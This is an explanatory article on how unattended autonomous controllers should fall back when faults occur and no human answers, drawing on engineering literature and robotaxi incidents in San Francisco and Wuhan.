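# What an unattended autonomous controller should do when something goes wrong and no human can be reached

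## The choices open to a machine when nobody answers

An unattended autonomous controller is a computer that runs a physical machine for long periods with no person on site. Such controllers run robotaxis, spacecraft, pumping stations, some trains and the cooling plants of data centres. Most have a link to people elsewhere, such as a control room, a mission team or an on-call engineer, but sometimes the link fails or nobody answers.

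An autonomous controller will eventually meet an anomaly, which is a reading, fault or situation that its design or training does not equip it to handle. The term includes false alarms as well as real faults, because a controller often cannot tell them apart when the reading arrives. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, gives the example of a satellite that turns more slowly than it should. A thruster valve may have stuck shut, debris may be blocking a propellant line, or an isolation valve may have closed. A check on the rate of turn can detect all of these faults but cannot distinguish between them, and it can also go off when the satellite is turning correctly but the sensor has failed. Engineers therefore group faults by their effects. NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, has more than 16,000 known failure modes, which reduce to about 1,300 scenarios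 that could cause the loss of the mission.

A controller's fallback is the behaviour it switches to when it stops relying on normal operation. Choosing a fallback is hard mainly because the person who could decide may not be available.

### Halt, degrade, continue, wait

Four responses are available.

- Halt: a shutdown valve on a gas line closes and the flow stops.
- Degrade: a car engine with a fault drops into limp-home mode and finishes the trip at reduced speed.
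- Continue: a ventilation fan keeps turning at full speed after one of its two temperature sensors dies.
- Wait: a robotaxi stands at a junction until a remote operator confirms that it may cross, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

Continuing to operate is the right response when the alarm is false, or when a spare part does the whole job of the broken one, even though it sounds like negligence. NC State's lecture slides, *Dependable Systems* (2025), use the phrase "Problem? What problem?" to describe the option of ignoring a fault.

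Stolte and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, formally define halting, degrading and continuing. They assign each combination of faults *f* an operability *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides the function, and −1 otherwise. A system that halts safely scores 0 and is called fail-safe. A system that scores 1 is fail-degraded if its available performance is below that of a fault-free system, and fail-operational if it is not. A score of −1 means fail-unsafe, which can result from stopping as well as from continuing. Each label applies to a combination of faults rather than to a whole machine. A car might be fail-safe for a dead camera but fail-unsafe for a dead camera plus a failed brake circuit, and that second case is enough to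 make it wrong to call the whole car fail-safe.

Waiting has no score of its own in this scheme because a machine that has asked for approval must still halt, run in a degraded mode or continue until the answer comes. What it physically does in the meantime is its holding behaviour, and if nobody ever answers, that is its entire response. The robotaxi at the junction holds by standing still. A spacecraft in safe mode holds by running in a reduced mode until the ground regains contact, which took 27 hours for the NEAR probe in 1998. A pump could hold in any of the three ways.

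Designers can leave the holding behaviour undefined without noticing. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car. The automated system cannot be relied on for a proper emergency manoeuvre either, because roadworks lie outside the conditions it can manage. With no defined response, the car may run into construction workers, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind. They propose letting a remotely guided car drive only where a dedicated onboard system could bring it to an adequate stop without the link.

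Developers of autonomous systems often rely on a human operator when something goes wrong. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 34 people answered a question about how autonomous components handle violations and errors while running. The most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%), autonomous action (16%), adapting the mission autonomously (14%), treating the event like any system failure (14%) and taking control away from the operator (3%). Respondents could pick several options, yet the figures add up to 97%, so they are probably shares of all the picks rather than of the people. The survey ran from April to June 2019, and 40% of its respondents worked in the space industry against 9% in the automotive industry, so the figures shouldn't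 be used to describe today's robotaxi fleets. About half the picks were ways of bringing in a person, and neither of those ways determines what the machine does until the person acts.

### Time to harm and time to answer

How long a machine can safely hold depends on the time to harm and the time to answer. The time to harm is how long its present behaviour can continue before damage or injury becomes likely. The time to answer is how long a competent human takes to respond, and it must account for the chance that nobody does.

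Johnson and colleagues call the time available to respond the "time to criticality", and they treat fault management as a race between the spreading effects of a failure and the response to it. The response time includes detection, diagnosis and decision as well as the action itself. If a tank will reach a critical state in thirty seconds and diagnosis takes a minute, a valve that closes in two seconds won't help.

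The physical process determines how quickly a controller must act. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make this point about robots in *Physical AI*, noting that slow planning and very fast corrections of contact can run side by side. A cold store that has lost its compressor may leave hours to respond, but a robot that loses its balance will cause harm before any human can react. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, therefore assigns balance, contact and collision to automatic protection on the machine itself. It reserves for humans the ambiguous and high-consequence decisions that leave enough time to think.

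The time to answer is easy to underestimate because the person who responds has to work out what is going on before giving useful advice. In remote assistance, a distant human advises or confirms while the machine keeps control of its own motion. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that the operator of a stranded car has to understand the situation inside and outside the vehicle, establish whether the cause of the stop has gone, and plan a way back into traffic. The same operator may be looking after several vehicles, perhaps with incomplete data, and the request arrives suddenly after hours of inactivity. Kröger and Brettin think errors are rather likely under those conditions, though they expect them to decrease with experience. The controller should not treat the wait as over when it gets a quick answer from somebody who has misread the scene.

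The machine's actions affect how much time remains before harm occurs. Slowing a pump with a hot bearing delays the harm and leaves more time for someone to answer, which is much of the case for degrading. Stopping the pump removes the danger to the bearing, but the sump it was emptying then starts to fill, which sets a new deadline.

A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain for a stated length of time without causing harm. Stolte and colleagues define it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", without saying for how long. That may be good enough for a car with a driver in it, but at a site that nobody will visit before morning, how long the state stays safe matters as much as the state itself. A stopped sump pump, for example, is in a safe state only while there is room in the sump.

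### Where switching off is safe and where it is not

"Fail safe" has a simple meaning for machines that are harmless without power. *Solutions for problems in Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems* (Rausand and Lundteigen, 2017) describes the usual arrangement in a process plant, a shutdown valve that stays open only while it has power. Engineers call this principle de-energise to trip. The valve closes whether the cause is a cut cable, a failed power supply or a deliberate command, so the controller does not need to diagnose the fault and no human has to answer.

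Choosing a safe fallback requires knowing the plant. Some equipment is safe only when a valve opens to release pressure, so a valve that springs shut would be the wrong choice. Traffic lights can fall back to red in all directions, but only while they have power.

The blowout preventer on top of an oil well seals the well by shearing through whatever is inside it. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that if a drill pipe or tool is in the way, the crew may do better to move it first or to try heavier drilling mud. They add that an accidental power cut that set off the shears could make matters worse. Designers may therefore make the device "energise to trip", which means it acts only when somebody or something applies power. A loss of power then no longer leads to a safe state by itself. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces, no power-off state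 is safe. Many such aircraft are almost impossible to fly without their automatic systems, so those systems have to keep working through the fault.

The same distinction applies to robots. An arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop safely, but a balancing robot may fall if it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds the examples of a platform carrying a person and a gripper holding something hot or fragile. It might be sensible for these machines to retreat in a controlled way or set the load down, but both require the controller to keep working for a while after something has gone wrong with it.

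A car in traffic falls between the valve and the aircraft, because it can stop but other vehicles are coming up behind it. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation most of the industry uses, defines a "minimal risk condition" that such a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. This is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin stress that it is only the least risky state available in the circumstances and may still be unsafe. A draft of ISO 21448, an international standard on driving automation, equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from the same body, kept the two separate.

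An earlier study by some of the researchers behind the roadworks example simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and on the study's assumptions the manoeuvre counted as unsafe. Brettin and colleagues conclude that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up somewhere harmless. That seems right, but it means that a car needs working perception to stop well, and failed perception is one of the more common reasons it might need to stop.

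### Monitors and false trips

A runtime monitor, which is software or hardware that watches the controller during operation, usually triggers the fallback. It compares the current state with a specification fixed in advance, as *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes. Most formal checking of software, by contrast, happens before the system runs. A threshold alone is not much use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for each monitored condition to have a required response, a deadline for that response and a named authority to resolve the event, because an alarm cannot protect anyone if it comes after the last chance to intervene.

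Monitors also cause false trips, which are protective shutdowns when nothing dangerous is happening. Johnson and colleagues explain that moving the threshold closer to normal readings catches more real failures but raises more false alarms, while moving it away does the reverse. They count false positives as a drawback of the protection itself, since adding a monitor adds new ways for the system to fail. Besides interrupting service, over-cautious criteria may cause needless corrective action, or even instability, in a system that was safe and stable, according to *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020).

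*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a robot experiment in which the monitor caught 73.5% of speed violations but only 24.8% of cases in which a human was too near. Most of the shortfall was deliberate, because the proximity check fired only above a sensitivity that the designers had reserved for workspaces shared with people. Raising the sensitivity everywhere would have caught more cases but also caused false alarms where nobody was around.

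Process plants ease the trade-off by using two thresholds. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a scheme in which pressure above the "high" mark raises an alarm and pressure above the "high high" mark closes the valve. The gap between the marks gives an operator time to investigate. On an unattended site, the value of that gap depends on how likely someone is to notice the alarm.

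### An invented example: a hot bearing at night

The best choice depends heavily on the chance that someone responds, as this example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a pump keeps a site dry, and one night its bearing reads hot. There is a 20% chance that the fault is real. Let *q* be the chance that someone competent responds within the hour.

If the pump keeps running and the fault is real, the damage costs 50,000, so the expected cost of this option is 10,000. Halting the pump spares the bearing but floods the site unless someone comes, and the flood costs 30,000. Running at half speed has an expected cost of 2,000. The last option is to raise the alarm and keep running at full speed while waiting. With a real fault, this costs 2,000 if someone arrives and 50,000 if nobody does.

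| Response | Expected cost | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue, no call | 0.2 × 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Halt | 30,000 × (1 − *q*) | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Half speed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Run on while waiting | 0.2 × (2,000*q* + 50,000(1 − *q*)) | 1,360 | 5,200 |

With a reliable engineer on call, waiting is the cheapest choice. With even odds of an answer it costs more than twice as much as half speed, and halting, which looks like the cautious option, becomes the worst of the four. Waiting beats half speed only when *q* is above about 0.83. (Above about 0.98 halting beats both, since someone nearly always arrives before the flood.)

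Wrongly choosing to wait also costs more than wrongly choosing half speed. A designer who believes *q* is 0.9 and chooses waiting pays 3,200 more than necessary if the truth is 0.5. One who chooses half speed when the engineer is in fact reliable wastes 640. Half speed is attractive because its cost does not depend on anybody answering. A pump that slows down and also raises the alarm should cost no more than 2,000 plus the call-out fee. Waiting is expensive in the table because the pump keeps running at full speed. A fixed-speed pump cannot slow down, so for it, running on while waiting remains the better choice until *q* reaches 0.98.

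False alarms also affect which option is best. If only 4% of the sensor's warnings are real, simply continuing costs 2,000, the same as running at half speed, assuming the half-speed cost doesn't change.

The most doubtful number is *q*, because the example treats it as independent of the fault, and often it will not be. Engineers call an event a common cause when it disables or confuses many machines, or several safeguards, at once. Lundteigen gives the example of a plant that puts the process shutdown, the emergency shutdown and the fire and gas protection into one system, where a single logic failure can disable all three. A common cause can also affect the people on call. The storm that fills the sump may bring down the phone line and set off alarms at twenty other stations that share the engineer, so a *q* measured on ordinary nights will be too high for a night like that.

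## San Francisco, December 2025: robotaxis that waited for a human's confirmation

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, were on the streets that day. Some stopped at dark junctions and stayed there until a person working remotely confirmed that they could go. Within a few hours, the power cut had overloaded the people on call to help the taxis.

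### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo's cars do their own driving. When the onboard system meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who reviews it and returns a piece of information or advice. The task may be as small as checking whether the cabin is clean, or it may involve suggesting a path round an obstacle. The onboard system then uses the advice or rejects it, and the agent goes back into a pool to take the next request from any car. Agents do not watch particular cars and cannot steer them. (Waymo does have a tool for nudging a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.)

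Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice, Waymo added that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. Only the American staff deal with collisions, police and towing.

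The median signal delay between a car and a centre is 150 milliseconds if the centre is in America and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. Neither delay matters much to a car stopped at a junction. Most of the response time is spent finding a free agent and waiting for them to look at the scene. Waymo told the senator that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. Those figures are for ordinary days, when requests arrive more or less independently.

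Outsiders could not have worked out how much spare capacity the system had. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a case in which a remote agent did respond but gave a Waymo car incorrect information. Federal crash investigators found that the car relied on it and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, although Waymo's cars are supposed to be able to reject bad advice.

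Waymo's cars are designed to respond to a lost connection by driving on until they find a suitable place to pull over. But a car that is still connected and has asked for confirmation at a dark signal waits until an agent handles the request. The long queue of requests therefore left cars waiting in the road, when a lost connection would have made them pull over.

Other companies describe designs that cover this case. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if a remote specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason", for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. These are the companies' own descriptions of what should happen, so they offer little evidence of how well the designs work in practice.

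The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that this holding behaviour bears on how the cars' automation should be classified. At level 4 on the SAE scale, a car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. At level 3, it may rely on a person to take over. Smith had written earlier in 2025 that he did not know what a Waymo car does while it awaits assistance. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. He has pushed for four years for a minimum standard in the definition of minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

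### From noon to eleven

On 30 January, Waymo (2026) filed the most detailed timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers. Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they stop, take their turn and cross. According to the company, this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours.

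At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. Passenger service continued. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, later told city supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered the hearing, reported that the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

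At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waiting for them stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back. It reopened the service the next day except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops. The commission's rules count a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it.

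Waymo's representative at first declined to give these numbers, citing trade secrets at a public conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

### The city's account

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage almost exactly (63 out of 1,593 is just under 4%). It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it must have confused stops with cars.

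The stop count doesn't measure the harm to emergency services. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of the city's emergency department, told the supervisors that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately". Her statement and the obstruction on the way to the substation fire are both hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon, though neither SFCTA nor Carroll gives a time.

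Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests that had delayed the agents, so the line for reporting stuck cars failed at the same time as the system for getting them moving. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up passing messages to the company himself, five of them in three hours. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes a text he sent at 5:46 pm, nine minutes before Waymo suspended service, about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue.

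Waymo cautions in its filing that many of the 1,593 stops may have had nothing to do with dark signals, because a car also logs a stop when it is stuck in a jam, at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The company adds that, without reviewing each stop by hand, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. This seems fair, since the whole area was gridlocked and human drivers were stuck too. But the filing gives no breakdown by cause, and at the March hearing Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A car that moved off after two minutes and one that moved off after forty count equally towards the 96%. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the commission that San Francisco's own records cannot give a comprehensive view of the effect on emergency response.

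### Why the queue formed so suddenly

A simple model shows how a fleet can run smoothly for hours and then stall. All of its numbers are assumed except the 829 cars and the 70 operators. Suppose each moving car meets a dark signal every 2 minutes, and each operator takes 60 seconds to answer a request. Let *p* be the share of these encounters that prompt a request.

When every car is moving, the fleet sends 829 × *p* / 2 requests a minute. The operators can answer 70 a minute, which matches the demand when *p* is about 17%. (The exact limit is nearer 18%, because the 70 cars getting an answer are not moving.) Below the limit there is almost no queue, but above it cars join the queue faster than the operators can release them.

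Initially, at *p* = 50%, the fleet sends 207 requests a minute and the backlog grows by 137 a minute. Waiting cars meet no new signals and send no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once the cars still moving send only 70 requests a minute. That happens when 140 / *p* cars are moving, which is 280 cars at 50%. The other 549 are stopped. Of these, 70 are getting an answer and 479 wait about 7 minutes for their turn.

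| Encounters that prompt a request | Cars standing still | Wait for a free operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 40 | almost none |
| 20% | about 130 | under 1 minute |
| 50% | about 550 | about 7 minutes |
| 100% | about 690 | about 9 minutes |

The queue is bounded only because most of the fleet has stopped. Keeping up with *p* at 50% would take about 166 operators. Bringing *p* back below 17% would work just as well without extra staff.

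The model overestimates how often the cars met dark signals. At the assumed rate, the fleet would meet 7,000 in 17 minutes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from the week after the outage, says that its cars crossed just over 7,000 in the whole day. Even if all those crossings had happened in one hour and half of them had prompted a request, 70 free operators taking a minute each would have kept up. But there was a backlog, so the capacity available for dark signals was probably much smaller than 70 answers a minute. The agents were also handling other cities and other kinds of request, and some answers may have taken well over a minute.

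Poor handling of the queue could also have contributed. Smith speculates that companies may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, and that this could cause worse delays than the shortage alone. In pictures from that evening, he noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that an agent has cleared to cross still can't move if the car in front is waiting for its own answer, and a system that treats every car as independent cannot identify which one to free first.

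### What Waymo changed

Waymo reported two technical fixes in its filing. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars in it more context and reduces the number of requests they send. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also now triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner.

The cars could already cross a dark junction before either fix, but a rule that they should get confirmation first in certain cases held some of them up. Waymo wrote in its December post that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now "refining them to match our current scale". An extra check takes only a few seconds of an agent's time when the fleet is small, but the same rule can stop the fleet when hundreds of cars are in one blackout. Waymo had not adjusted the rule as its fleet grew.

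The regional flag replaces hundreds of separate questions with one decision by a person who can see the whole outage. That looks like a clear improvement, but if someone sets the flag wrongly, or leaves it on after the lights come back, every car in the region will act on the same error.

The alert addresses the slower decision of when to take the fleet off the road. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. On the company's timeline, that would have been about 5 pm, some 55 minutes before it did. If Carroll is right about when the trouble began, it would have been hours earlier. Koopman also asked what would have happened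 in an earthquake. A blackout flag would help in an earthquake only if Waymo could still reach the cars to set it.

### July 2026: cars that ran out of battery

The next mass stoppage in San Francisco, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. Crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge filled the roads of the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and the traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Some idled for so long that their batteries ran out in the road. Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to clear them (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

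A stopped electric robotaxi still uses power for its computers and sensors, so it can stay stopped for only a limited time, much like the sump that fills while the pump is off. Once the battery is empty, a remote agent can't help and the car needs a tow truck. Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) notes that stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks too.

It is unclear how much remote assistance contributed that night. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 stuck cars at once even if the cars could reach them. He was explaining how such a jam can happen, not reporting investigators' findings. Waymo said only that extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. A controller that took account of the car's battery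 could at least move the car to a side street or depot while it had enough charge to get there, if traffic allowed.

A stationary car can also endanger the person inside it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, retells a passenger's account of a night in May when two vandals attacked his immobilised Waymo and shattered the windshield. For about ten minutes he could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

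### Rules and recalls up to November 2026

California had tightened its rules before the July jam. Under regulations approved on 28 April, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes on hold in December. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, officials can also order a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. A car can't obey such an order in time if it must first wait several minutes for someone to approve its next move.

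In mid-July, Lurie asked the state for further standards, including a requirement that companies prove before deployment that they can keep traffic moving at large events. A member of Congress introduced a bill that would require emergency response plans and a hotline staffed around the clock, KQED reported.

In 2026 Waymo also had cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. In June it recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. In mid-November California's Department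 of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

More remote agents would probably not have prevented these incidents. A car requests help when its own software registers uncertainty, and the cars that drove on into closed lanes seem to have missed the anomaly. No fallback can correct that unless something else triggers it. At the dark signals, the cars requested help too readily for a fleet of that size.

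The second November recall concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision that happened after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver told to stop by an officer would normally stay stopped if a truck passed between them. The car seems to have lacked this behaviour, and Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

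The two recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, about 50% more than the fleet of 3,000 in February. If there were still about 70 agents on duty, each would now cover about 64 cars instead of 43. Waymo says its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, so the agents may be no busier on an ordinary day. But a lower average is little evidence that they could keep up with requests during the next blackout. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software fix for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

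## Two robotaxi fallbacks that caused harm: Wuhan 2026 and San Francisco 2023

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stood still because they were waiting for a person's confirmation. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped in moving traffic, apparently for a different reason. A fault probably triggered a rule that halted them wherever they were, when pulling over would have been better. A car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had made the opposite mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. After hitting a pedestrian and stopping, it began to pull over with her underneath.

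### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. Wuhan is its largest fully driverless area in China, at about 3,000 square kilometres (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). Police in the city began receiving calls at 8:57 pm about Apollo Go cars blocking the road, and traffic officers and company staff went out to deal with them (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

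The police statement, issued early the next morning, attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries. GDN Online attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a retrospective from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技, puts the number at 80 to 100 and places the cars on main roads, including the second and third ring roads. It also reports several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid a stopped car. These collisions are compatible with the police statement, since rear-end collisions don't always injure anyone.

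One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. A journey of about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Lu could open the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue".

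Other passengers had different experiences with the same emergency equipment. In one account relayed by FintecDaily, a screen message said staff would arrive in about five minutes. When no one had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got permission to leave the car. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up every time, and the passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

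The promise of help in five minutes might have been realistic for a single breakdown, but that night staff had to reach dozens of cars through the traffic jams those cars were causing. Customer service also seems to have been organised around single breakdowns. When City News Service asked about the stoppage, a representative claimed to know nothing of a wider fault and offered to look into it only if given a vehicle number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

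### Did a lost connection stop the cars?

"System failure" is vague. The retrospective gives a more specific explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place. It states this as fact but doesn't name a source.

Some evidence supports a lost connection as the cause. The automated voice and at least one customer service agent cited a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that a communication breakdown was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at once. But simultaneous stops show only that the cars were affected by a common cause, which could also have been a faulty update sent to every car. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go had suspended service in August 2024 because of a fault in its maps. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo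 Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also did not rule out a flaw in the algorithms. A lost connection remains the most likely explanation, but nobody has published the evidence needed to confirm it or rule it out.

Lu said that his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system had responded. If he is right, the car could still drive after it had stopped, and a person or a system could still reach it. It would then have stayed in the lane because of its rule or because it was waiting for a command, not because it was physically unable to leave.

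Waymo's cars are meant to pull over when they lose their connection, and Zhu thought the Apollo Go cars should ideally have done the same. A self-driving car should not need the cloud to pull over, although nobody outside Baidu knows which functions of its cars depend on the cloud. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxi fleets especially vulnerable to shutdowns. A fleet is even more vulnerable if its cars stop in the road when they lose the cloud, because a single failure then turns every car being driven into an obstruction.

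### Four months off the road

Wuhan's transport bureau announced on 2 April that it had begun investigating and would publish its conclusions. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause of the failure or the changes it had made, and had not answered questions sent on 26 August. In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) claimed an "outstanding safety record" for the service and did not mention Wuhan.

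Since 18 August, Apollo Go's terms of service have listed network failures, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride. The company has thus acknowledged that the connection may fail again, but it has not explained what its cars will do if that happens.

Early reports about the return of service were wrong or premature. Customer service told Wang's outlet that operations had resumed, but the company confirmed a citywide suspension on 1 April. In July, according to the retrospective, most of the cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. In early August, passengers could again order rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes the reopened roads as mostly suburban and quieter than those in the centre. In one district, users could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

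Restarting on quieter roads was sensible because a car that stops in its lane does less harm there. But that would be true even if Baidu had not changed the rule, so a few months of uneventful suburban trips would not be much evidence that the cars could handle a lost connection on the Third Ring Road.

The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors. China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations were back in force by 23 July. By then, China had also drafted a mandatory standard that would require cars to cope with lost communications by themselves.

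### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise crash began when a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of the robotaxi. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the root cause, concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan up to that first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

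The robotaxi then hit the woman and stopped. Staying there would have worked as a fallback, but the software had classified the impact as a side collision, which it was designed to handle by pulling over. The woman was pinned between the wheels (Fortune, 2024), and the car dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles put the car's top speed during this manoeuvre at 7 mph, or about 10 feet per second. If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, it averaged half that, and the dragging lasted roughly four seconds. No remote assistant could have understood the scene and intervened in that time. In Wuhan, people had up to two hours to move the cars.

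Pulling over after a side collision is often a good idea. A driver whose car has been scraped would normally clear the road before inspecting the damage, and a robotaxi that stopped in its lane after every scrape would cause traffic jams and perhaps further crashes. Cruise's software pulled over after a different kind of crash, where that was the wrong response.

The car pulled over because of three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was mistaken about its own position. The manoeuvre itself worked as designed, but the software needed to recognise that it had lost track of a person.

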